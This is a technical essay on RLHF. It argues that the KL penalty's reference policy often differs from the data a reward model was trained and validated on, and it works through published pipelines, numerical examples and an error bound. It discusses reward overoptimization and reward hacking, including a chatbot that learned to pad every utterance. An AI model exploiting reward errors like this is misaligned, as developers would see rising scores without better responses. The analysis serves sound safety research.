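# Mismatch between the KL reference policy and the data a reward model was trained on

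## How a reward model and a KL penalty work together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Raters compare responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which response they would prefer, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Because the reward model predicts human judgment imperfectly, developers usually subtract a penalty from its score. The penalty grows as the language model moves away from a fixed earlier model, the reference policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

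The usual justification for the KL penalty is that the reward model is accurate near the reference policy. This requires the reference policy to write the same kinds of responses that raters judged and that developers later used to check the reward model. Those responses often came from other models. The language model being trained can then stay close to the reference policy and still write responses very different from any the raters compared.

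### From demonstrations to a reward model

Pretraining first teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The pretrained model continues text well but has no particular tendency to do what a user wants, a gap that *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls an objective mismatch. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step toward closing this gap. It continues next-token training on examples of good responses, which teaches the model to imitate them but doesn't tell it what made them good.

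Developers collect human comparisons by sampling two or more responses y for each prompt x and asking a rater to pick the best. Picks are easier to work with than scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that the ratings drifted as raters got used to the changing samples.

To turn picks into a numerical reward, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r(x,y) and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in scores:

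P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, and developers train it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser of each comparison, they minimize

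loss = −average of log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

The loss depends only on differences in score, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and developers fix the zero point by convention. The loss is averaged only over the comparisons in the dataset, so a kind of response that no rater compared contributes nothing to it, and the network's score for that kind of response is extrapolation. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the result as misgeneralization, meaning wrong reward values on inputs absent from training. The distribution of responses that raters did compare is the feedback distribution, μ.

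### The penalized objective and its solution

In the last stage the language model becomes a policy, π, meaning a rule that assigns each possible response a probability given the prompt. The training algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), samples responses from the policy, scores them and nudges the policy toward the ones that scored well. The objective is

maximize: average of r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

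with prompts from some prompt distribution ρ and responses from π itself. The reference policy π_ref is most often the SFT model, which is also where training starts. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it.

For a given prompt, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. Because π(y|x) weights each term, the sum is an average over the policy's outputs, and it grows quickly when the policy favors responses that are improbable under the reference. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so in practice the code samples a response and subtracts its log probability under the reference from its log probability under the policy. In the usual implementation, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement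 Learning* (2026), the reward is given once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Regularization*, derives by rearranging terms. Define a new policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. For any policy π, the objective then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π = π*. So the optimum takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β). Real training only approaches this. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap from the optimum after two million sampled continuations, and longer training closed most of it.

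Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. The optimal policy depends on β.

| β | Factor applied to B, exp(1/β) | Probability of B at the optimum | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 | 1.96 |

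As β shrinks toward zero, B's probability approaches 1 and the KL approaches log 10, about 2.30 nats. If the reference gave a third response zero probability, that response would stay at zero for every β.

Suppose raters would hate B, but the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1. Every number in the table stays the same, because the formula uses only the reference's probabilities and the reward model's scores, and the raters' data affect the result only through those scores. The less probable B is under the reference, the more the penalty protects against it, whether or not any rater ever compared a response like it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not repair the proxy.

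Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. Practice has shifted for tasks where a program can check the answer and no learned reward model is involved. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists recent systems for tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, whose developers dropped the penalty. Lambert attributes this to checkable rewards being much less prone to exploitation. Tasks that only human judgment can score still raise the question of where a reward model is accurate.

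### Why the penalty was supposed to work

The reasoning comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed log of past actions and cannot try new ones. The system that took the logged actions is the behavior policy. The algorithm estimates the value of each action from the log and favors the action with the highest estimate. Its estimates are good for actions the behavior policy took often but noisy for rare ones, so choosing the highest estimate tends to select rare actions whose values are overestimated. An algorithm that could explore would try those actions and correct its estimates, but an offline algorithm cannot. The remedy is to keep the new policy close to the behavior policy, so that it mostly chooses actions the log covers well.

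Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the remedy to chatbots. They logged 14,232 exchanges between people and bots and trained new bots on the log, with rewards for signs of enjoyment such as positive sentiment and laughter. An earlier method had fitted a generative model to the logged data and restricted the policy to that model's samples. Jaques and colleagues instead penalized KL from a dialogue model pretrained on much more text, which they argued would give a more robust estimate than a model fitted to a small log. They said they used the penalty because it favors choices that are "realistic, and likely to be in the batch".

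Bots trained with the KL penalty earned total human ratings between 13.98 and 14.67, against 10.58 to 11.91 for bots trained without it. One of the unpenalized bots had learned to ask a question every turn and pad each utterance to the maximum length. The reference policy was a single pretrained model, although the log came from more than 40 dialogue models with different architectures and training data. The team also tried a reference that averaged several models, with each model's share of the log as one possible weight, which comes close to reconstructing the behavior policy. It scored 14.44 against 14.67 for the single model, a difference well inside the margins of error, so the experiment doesn't show whether using a single model lowered the ratings.

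The argument also applies to RLHF, except that the reward function is what goes wrong away from the training data. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that an RLHF policy trains on fresh samples of its own, so its estimates of which actions beat the average are sound. They say the penalty's main purpose is to limit the consequences of reward errors by keeping the policy near the training distribution, but they also prove that it can fail when those errors are heavy-tailed.

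Ziegler and colleagues, who took the KL penalty from Jaques's work, used it to encourage varied output, keep the text coherent and on topic, and stop the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid". This last claim had a solid basis in the offline version of their experiment, because the reference policy was also the behavior policy, the one that generated the reward model's training data. They sampled four continuations per prompt from the original language model, had raters pick the best, trained the reward model on those choices, and then penalized KL from the same original model. The one difference was that raters saw only continuations with a sentence break in the right place, cut off at the break. The team accounted for this by giving any continuation without such a break a fixed reward of −1.

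They also ran an online version, in which they kept collecting comparisons of the current policy's samples and retrained the reward model 19 times. The feedback distribution therefore changed with the policy, while the reference stayed fixed. Raters preferred the online policies for summarization, but the two versions did about equally well on the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style.

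A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave the penalty two purposes. One was to keep the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of outputs. The other was that the penalty "ensures" that the policy's summaries do not become "too different" from the ones used to train the reward model, a stronger claim than Ziegler and colleagues had made. The raters had compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy, various baselines and the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The penalty, however, measured distance from the SFT model alone. The paper kept the earlier justification even though a fine-tuned model had replaced the behavior policy as the reference. The claim has some basis, because the SFT model supplied some of the comparisons, and the wider mix may well have made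 the reward model more robust. But the KL term did not measure how far the policy's summaries were from the reward model's training data.

Recent work still makes this substitution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same rationale, that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) more carefully note that preference data usually come from earlier policies or a mixture of them. But they then use π_ref for both that mixture and the model from which the penalty measures distance, which makes the two identical by definition. In a training run, the two are identical only if the developers penalize KL from the mixture, and the standard recipe uses a single model.

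### How far is too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training policies against an early version of their reward model with a range of values of β, then asking raters to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted continued gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The penalty works only when β is large enough, and collecting enough human labels to map out how large that is would be too expensive.

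Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The team held back 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and measure the gold reward at every step at almost no expense.

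The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept climbing, the pattern they named overoptimization. They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and whose KL from the initial policy is log n − (n−1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they fitted these curves to the gold reward:

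best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the RL curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The team chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller b, so they could be optimized further. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance.

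Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to samples leaving the proxy's training distribution, which supports the original rationale. For example, a proxy might learn to reward length because longer answers were better in its training data, and continue to reward it long after extra length has stopped helping. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent random noise, the gold reward would not fall, because raising the proxy would still raise it, only more slowly. With equal variance in the noise and the gold reward, the gold reward would rise half as much as the proxy.

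They had less success with the KL penalty, whose coefficient they varied with policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL distance from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. Its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping training early, and they set it to zero in all their other experiments. They warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters, and PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the growth of KL even without a penalty. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and cautioned that a small, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially while using little KL. A KL distance that is safe for one method therefore may not be safe for another.

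Later work supports these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and studied how the safe KL distance depends on the amount of feedback. In their theory, for a KL budget K and M comparisons, the achievable gain grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, raises the theoretical limit on the gain by roughly 40%. The square-root form fitted the peak gold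 rewards of their smallest proxies with an R² of 0.992, but plain log M reached 0.990, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

The rationale's premise roughly held in both gold-model studies. Gao and colleagues had the gold model label pairs of the policy's own responses, and Aouad and colleagues sampled their responses from the reference policy. Both studies still found overoptimization, so matching the reference policy to the feedback data does not prevent it. The distances at which these curves peak were measured in the matched case.

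## Where the feedback samples, the validation data and the reference come from

Gao and colleagues could match their feedback data to their policy because labels from a gold reward model cost them almost nothing. Human labels are expensive, so developers keep, pool and share them while the models they train keep changing. The rated responses, the reward model's validation data and the KL reference policy therefore tend to be chosen separately, sometimes by different organizations.

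### Three distributions and the decisions behind them

The feedback distribution, μ(y|x), gives the probability that a response raters saw for prompt x was y. Developers fix it when they choose which models to sample for the raters, before the reward model exists. If a fraction c_m of the responses comes from source m, which writes y with probability π_m(y|x), then

μ(y|x) = Σ c_m π_m(y|x), summed over the sources

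A source can be a language model or a person. If it is a model, the distribution of its samples also depends on the sampling settings. Developers often sample at a temperature T other than 1, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives two one-token responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.7, the second appears only 4% of the time. The KL penalty normally uses the probabilities at temperature 1, so a model's samples can follow a different distribution from the one in the penalty, even when the weights are the same.

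μ also leaves out which responses raters compared with each other. Suppose half the responses are formal and half are casual, and raters only ever compare formal with formal and casual with casual. Adding 10 to the score of every formal response would leave the training loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on differences within pairs. Raters would have judged plenty of both kinds, but nothing in their choices would settle which kind they prefer.

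The validation distribution, ν(x,y), is the distribution of prompts and responses used to measure the reward model's accuracy. Accuracy is usually the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. If developers hold out part of their own comparisons for validation, ν is close to μ, but if they use a public benchmark, ν is whatever distribution the benchmark's creators chose.

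Developers usually choose the reference policy, π_ref, last of the three, by naming a saved model when they launch the reinforcement learning run. Changing it takes a line of configuration, whereas changing μ takes new labels. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, normally penalized KL from a supervised fine-tuned model. In a side experiment, they measured it from the pretrained GPT-3 instead, which required no new comparisons. They raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value, to see whether that would restore lost abilities, but it didn't.

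The prompt distribution ρ can also differ between feedback collection, validation and policy training, so two stages that sample from the same model can still produce different text.

### Five documented pipelines

The table below compares five projects. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat models. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues built a public dataset of GPT-4's judgments. They trained a reward model, UltraRM, on that dataset and other data, then used it to train a chat model, UltraLM-13B. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trains models to find security flaws in code. One of its methods is direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model but still compares the policy with a reference.

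| Pipeline | Sources of the feedback responses | Validation data | KL reference | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users, six supervised models, best-of-n samples, PPO policies | Comparisons on held-out posts, plus news summaries and edited summaries | The final supervised model of the policy's size | Reddit posts |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly supervised policies, some PPO policies. Shares and versions: not given | Rankings on held-out prompts, split by customer | A separate supervised model for each policy size | Feedback: 80% from customers, 20% from labelers. PPO: customers only |
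| *Llama 2* | Two chat model variants per prompt, at varying temperatures, plus public datasets. Variants: not given | 1,000 comparisons from each batch, plus public datasets | The "original policy". Which model that is: not given | Feedback: written by annotators. PPO: "our dataset" |
| Cui and colleagues | 17 models, plus three public preference datasets | Four public datasets of human preferences | Not given, nor is β | Feedback: six public instruction sets, plus the added datasets' own prompts. PPO: the UltraFeedback instructions |
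| *From SFT to RL* | Eight samples per query from the supervised model | No separate reward model to check | The same supervised model | Queries about flaws in code |

Only *From SFT to RL* takes all of its feedback responses from the reference. In the other projects, the reference generated a small or unknown share. Stiennon and colleagues documented their sources best. Their appendix lists the two sources of summaries for each group of comparisons used to train the final reward models, about 64,700 comparisons in all. Adding up the counts gives each source's share of the summaries that raters saw.

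| Source | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| Four earlier supervised models | 46% |
| Reddit users | 22% |
| PPO policies trained on earlier reward models | 18% |
| Best-of-n samples | 10% |
| Final supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters | 3% |
| Final supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.5% |

The last two rows show the references for the team's two main runs. The smaller reference produced only 3% of the summaries, but another 20% came from PPO or best-of-n versions of it, so the smaller run was better matched than the 3% alone implies. The data included no such versions of the larger reference, and only about 650 comparisons, 1% of the total, included a summary from the larger reference itself. Stiennon and colleagues explain that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose what seemed best at the time.

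The larger run still produced the better policy. Raters preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time, after adjusting for length. So a reward model can be useful to a policy even when the policy's reference wrote almost none of the reward model's training data, at least when the other sources do the same narrow task. Every model in the list had learned to summarize Reddit posts in under 48 tokens, so their summaries were probably similar. Raters also often compared summaries from different sources, and in 44% of the comparisons, one summary came from a model and the other from the person who wrote the post.

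UltraFeedback covers far more varied text. For each of 63,967 instructions, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4 and included UltraLM-13B. If the draws were uniform, UltraLM-13B generated about 6% of the responses. UltraFeedback supplied 340,025 of the 749,702 pairs used to train UltraRM, so UltraLM-13B's share of the full training set would be under 3%. Even those responses were not ordinary UltraLM-13B samples, because the team added a randomly chosen principle to the system prompt before each response to draw out more varied behavior.

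*Llama 2* does not specify which model served as the KL reference. Meta's team first fine-tuned the model on its own highest-scoring samples, a method called rejection sampling, and later ran PPO on the result. The "original policy" in the KL term could therefore be the supervised model or the rejection-sampling checkpoint that PPO started from. These can be quite different models, and β, which was 0.01 or 0.005 depending on model size, is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Later documentation has not resolved this. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, quotes Meta's account of how it mixed its own preference data with public datasets and finds no related information in the follow-up work.

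### What the validation data contained

Holding out comparisons keeps ν close to μ, but the two can still differ. Stiennon and colleagues chose among reward models using only the held-out labels that the labeler had marked with high confidence. They set each labeler's cutoff so that labels above it would agree with the researchers about 80% of the time, compared with 73% across the training data. This filter removes noise but also shifts ν toward pairs that are easy to tell apart. Two of the researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a person, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same reinforcement learning policy. The accuracy a reward model can reach therefore depends on which sources the validation set pairs.

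Ouyang and colleagues split their data so that no customer appeared in both training and validation. This is a sound precaution against memorizing one customer's habits, but it left heavier users in the validation set, where customers averaged 28 prompts each, compared with 5 in training. They also tested whether the reward model generalized to new people by training on four groups of labelers and testing on a fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. This is good evidence about new raters, but the response sources stayed roughly the same, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how the reward model would score responses from new models.

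The choice of ν can change the reported accuracy by more than most improvements to a reward model. Meta's helpfulness model scored 63.2% on held-out comparisons of Llama 2-Chat's responses and 80.0% on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of Reddit comments. The lower figure is for the kind of responses the policy would write. But the Llama 2-Chat test set pooled comparisons from every weekly batch, so it also included responses from versions that Meta had since replaced.

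Validation data can also affect training. Meta used a separate reward model for safety, and during PPO a safety score below 0.15 overrode the helpfulness score. The team picked 0.15 because, on its safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe, and 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it. Both rates could be quite different at the same threshold for a policy whose responses differ from those in the test set.

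For UltraRM, ν and the policy had no model in common. Cui and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 71.0% on four datasets of human preferences, all older than UltraLM-13B. Three of the four had also supplied training data. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy was 65.2%. They ran one check on the policy's own responses, sampling 16 from UltraLM-13B and keeping the one that UltraRM scored highest. This raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% with a single sample to 91.5%. This shows that UltraRM could rank UltraLM-13B's responses usefully, although the judge was GPT-4, which had also supplied the UltraFeedback labels.

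Prompts also shifted between reward modeling and PPO. Labelers invented about a fifth of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward data at OpenAI's request, while every PPO prompt came from a customer. This shift was mild because most of the reward prompts came from customers too. Llama 2's annotators wrote all of their own prompts, following instructions to make the safety prompts adversarial.

### How theory merges the feedback distribution and the reference

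Theoretical papers usually need to measure how far a policy is from the reward model's training data, and many measure that distance from π_ref. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) at first keep the data distribution separate from π_ref. They draw prompts from ρ and the two responses that a rater compares from μ. They note that the paper that introduced DPO assumes μ = π_ref, while other papers allow the two to differ. They then define coverage using μ, which covers a policy π if the density ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) stays below some constant for every prompt and response. For the proofs that follow, they set μ = π_ref, which puts π_ref in the denominator.

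The ratio they started with is a product of two others:

π(y|x)/μ(y|x) = [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] × [π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x)]

The KL penalty acts on the first factor. The second depends only on choices developers made before training, and it equals 1 when μ = π_ref. Suppose the reference was 50 times as likely as the feedback sources to write a certain kind of response, and the policy has become twice as likely as the reference to write it. The policy then writes it 100 times as often as it appeared in the feedback, but the KL term reflects only the doubling.

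Assuming μ = π_ref is reasonable for Song and colleagues' question of whether PPO-style methods can work with less coverage than DPO needs. Both kinds of method start from the same comparisons, and having one fewer distribution simplifies the proofs. But a guarantee proved under this assumption applies to a run with other data only if μ also covers π_ref. The paper's experiments include chat models trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from models ranging from Pythia-12B to GPT-4, and no single reference model can have the same distribution as that pool.

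Tang and colleagues, who use π_ref for both the feedback mixture and the KL reference, write the reward model's training distribution as

D_train(x,y) = ρ_label(x) π_ref(y|x)

where ρ_label is the distribution of prompts in the preference data. They keep this separate from ρ, the distribution of prompts on which they evaluate the policy, so their theory can represent a change of prompts but not a reference that differs from the feedback sources. In their bound on the reward error, a policy that starts from π_ref with unchanged prompts starts exactly on the reward model's training distribution.

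To penalize KL from the mixture itself, developers would have to compute the probability of every sampled response under every source, which means running all of the source models during training. This is impossible for much of the data, because nobody can compute the probability that a Reddit user would have written a particular summary, and the UltraFeedback pool includes GPT-4, ChatGPT and Bard, whose developers never released the weights.

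Introductions for other fields present it as standard practice to use the same model as the source of the preference data and as the reference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the supervised model in both roles, but this is fully true of only one project in the table.

### When the merger is accurate and what breaks it

The equality μ = π_ref holds when developers sample responses at temperature 1 from the model they will later use as the reference, and have raters judge them without filtering. The offline experiment by Ziegler and colleagues came close to this. *From SFT to RL* also comes close. Its supervised model writes eight chains of reasoning for each query, and a judge sorts each query's chains into preferred and dispreferred responses. The stated reason for sampling this way is to minimize the shift between the supervised model and the policy.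 The sorting may still reweight the responses, since any rule that favors clear contrasts will drop middling ones.

Pooling data from many models weakens the equality gradually. If the reference wrote a fraction c of the responses to each prompt, then μ(y|x) is at least c π_ref(y|x), because the other sources can only add to it. The second factor in the product above is therefore at most 1/c. This bound is about 33 if the reference wrote 3% of the responses and 200 if it wrote 0.5%, and there is no bound if it wrote none. These are worst cases, and the actual ratio will be much lower wherever the other sources write similar text.

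In recent open pipelines, the reference policy often wrote none of the responses in at least part of the preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO stage of OLMo 3, an openly documented family of language models from 2025. In one block of 125,000 pairs, the preferred response always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. DPO's reference is usually the supervised model that training starts from, and that model wrote none of these responses. For another block, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 open models.

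Reusing a reward model has the same effect, because the new user inherits its μ and ν and supplies a different reference. This can happen within a single project. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using one reward model with 6 billion parameters. Each size had its own supervised reference, so at most one of the three could match the feedback distribution. OpenAI did not use a reward model with 175 billion parameters because it was unstable in training and took a lot of compute to run. Cui and colleagues released UltraRM and suggested that others use it directly to align their own models, in which case the feedback data predate the reference.

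Developers can also start with a reference that matches the reward model's training data, then lose the match by improving the model. Suppose a team collects comparisons from its supervised model, trains a reward model on them, and then runs DPO on the same comparisons before starting PPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this sequence and notes that the DPO model replaces the supervised model in PPO's KL term. The comparisons still come from the supervised model, but the reference now generates responses that DPO has shifted toward what raters preferred. Retraining the supervised model on better demonstrations would break the match in the same way. In both cases, the KL from the new reference starts at zero, so the KL that developers monitor during training doesn't reveal the change.

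Validating on a public benchmark separates ν from the reference even when μ and π_ref agree, because benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 supply responses chosen in advance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) built a benchmark from 16,038 human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The answers came from 20 leading models. The selection favored models that had already been through some form of RLHF, whose answers were expected to be harder to judge. A supervised reference has not been through RLHF, so accuracy on the Arena data is measured on responses from a different kind of model than the one training starts from. Those responses may be closer to what the policy produces later in training, but a developer would have to compare the two to find out.

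## When the reference policy lies outside the tested region

The tested region is the set of prompts and responses that the validation distribution ν samples often enough for developers to know the reward model's error there. A KL penalty can keep a policy in this region only if the reference policy is already in it. If the reference often produces responses that almost never appear in the validation data, a policy identical to the reference is outside the tested region before training begins, even though its KL divergence is zero.

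### What the penalty leaves out

For a given prompt, the density ratio π(y|x)/ν(y|x) measures how much more often the policy writes a response than the validation data contain it. It splits into two factors, just as π/μ did:

π(y|x)/ν(y|x) = [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] × [π_ref(y|x)/ν(y|x)]

The denominator is now ν because μ determines what the reward model learned, while ν determines where anyone has checked it. As before, training changes only the first factor. Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's outputs gives

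KL(π‖ν) = KL(π‖π_ref) + average over π of log[π_ref(y|x)/ν(y|x)]

The KL penalty penalizes only the first term. That term is an average over responses, so it can stay small even when the policy gives a few responses much higher probability than the reference policy does.

Suppose A is a class of responses, such as answers with footnotes, that the models behind the validation data almost never produced. The reference policy learned to produce them from newer demonstrations, and training makes them even more common. The validation data, the reference policy and the trained policy differ only in how often A appears. The relative frequencies of responses within A are the same in all three, as are those of responses outside A. The reward model overrates every response in A by 5 and scores all others correctly.

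| | Validation data, ν | Reference, π_ref | Policy, π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Density ratio to ν on A | 1 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Reward model's mean error | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The policy's KL from the reference is only 0.14 nats. But the mean error is already 0.25 under the reference itself, where the KL is zero, and that is 500 times the error under ν. A validation set of 2,000 responses would probably miss this error, because it has an 82% chance (0.9999 to the power 2,000) of containing no responses from A.

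Measuring how far the reference is from the validation data is of limited help, because the policy can be far from that data even when KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖ν) are both small. Here they add up to 0.40 nats, but KL(π‖ν) is 1.34. This is possible because KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so KL(π‖ν) can exceed the sum of the other two. KL(π_ref‖ν) averages log(π_ref/ν) over the reference's outputs, 5% of which are in A, and equals 0.26. The formula above averages the same quantity over the policy's outputs, 20% of which are in A, and gets 1.20.

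If all responses are equally good, π is also the exact optimum of the standard objective at a β of about 3.2. During training, the average score rises from 0.25 to 1.0 while the responses get no better, and to a developer this looks like a healthy gain for very little KL. With β at 1, the optimal policy would write A 89% of the time, because the reference already writes A often enough that the higher score outweighs the KL penalty. Raising β moves the policy back toward the reference, but even at infinite β, where the two are identical, the mean error is 0.25.

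### Untested responses are not always wrong

A large π_ref/ν means that developers don't know the error on those responses, which could still be small. If the reward model scored A correctly, the mean error would be zero, but every probability and KL in the example would stay the same, as would the 82% of validation sets that miss A.

Reward models can also correctly score responses that weren't in their training data. They use the same parameters for all responses, so what they learn from one kind affects how they score others. Song and colleagues study this effect, called function approximation, in preference training more generally. They show that it can let a policy find the best response even when the data doesn't include it, and that without it DPO can mistakenly make worse responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues' larger summarization run is an encouraging example for reward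 models.

A reward model can be wrong inside the tested region too. If raters prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, and the same raters label the validation set, the reward model will score well despite learning their bias. More validation data from those raters would not reveal the problem. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) draw a similar distinction between offline reinforcement learning, where the difficulty is missing data, and reward hacking, where the reward function is misspecified.

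Developers can find out whether the reward model also misjudges an untested response by sampling from the reference and asking raters. To have a 95% chance of seeing a response from A, a developer would need about 30,000 samples from ν but only 59 from the reference. Around 200 reference samples would supply ten. The reward model would predict that each of the ten beats an equally good response from outside A 99% of the time, while raters would choose the response from A about half the time, so even ten comparisons would probably expose the error. This is much cheaper than collecting a new preference dataset, and developers can do it before any reinforcement learning.

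### A bound on the reward error

Tang and colleagues prove a bound on how much the error can grow between the validation data and the policy. Its terms separate the reward model's accuracy from the policy's distance. They state the bound for the reward model's training distribution, but the proof works for any starting distribution, including ν.

Let e(x,y) be the learned reward minus the true reward, and let w be the density ratio of the policy's prompts and responses to those in the validation data. In the worked example the prompts are the same, so w = π(y|x)/ν(y|x). Averaging the error over the policy's outputs is the same as averaging w × e over the validation distribution:

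average over π of e = average over ν of (w × e)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares:

|average over ν of (w × e)| ≤ √(average over ν of w²) × √(average over ν of e²)

The average of w over ν is 1, because the policy's probabilities sum to one. The chi-squared divergence χ²(π‖ν) is the average over ν of (w − 1)², which expands to the average of w² minus 1. Substituting gives the bound:

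|mean error under π| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖ν)) × √(mean squared error under ν)

Tang and colleagues call the first factor the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when the policy matches the validation data and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare in the data.

In the worked example, w is 2,000 on A and about 0.8 elsewhere. The average of w² is 0.0001 × 2,000² + 0.9999 × 0.8², or about 400.6, so the coverage coefficient is about 20.0. The mean squared error under ν is 0.0001 × 25 = 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05. The bound is 20.0 × 0.05, or about 1.0, which is almost exactly the policy's actual mean error. Cauchy–Schwarz is tight when the two multiplied quantities are proportional, and here both w and e are large on A and small elsewhere. Optimization tends to push policies toward this worst case because it increases the probability of overrated responses.

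Treating π_ref and ν as the same distribution badly underestimates the error. The coverage coefficient of π relative to π_ref is only 1.21, and multiplying it by the root mean squared error on the validation data gives 0.06, about a sixteenth of the true error. The bound is valid with π_ref as the starting distribution only if the squared error is also measured on responses from π_ref. The root mean squared error on those responses is 1.12, which gives a bound of 1.36.

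The bound is more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for certifying a particular policy. When a validation set misses A, the estimated mean squared error in this example is zero, and so is the estimated bound. Tang and colleagues also note that the squared error usually can't be determined from raters' comparisons, since nobody observes the true reward. Computing the coefficient for broad classes of responses can understate it, because dividing responses more finely can raise χ² but never lower it. If the policy can produce a response that has zero probability under ν, the coefficient is infinite.

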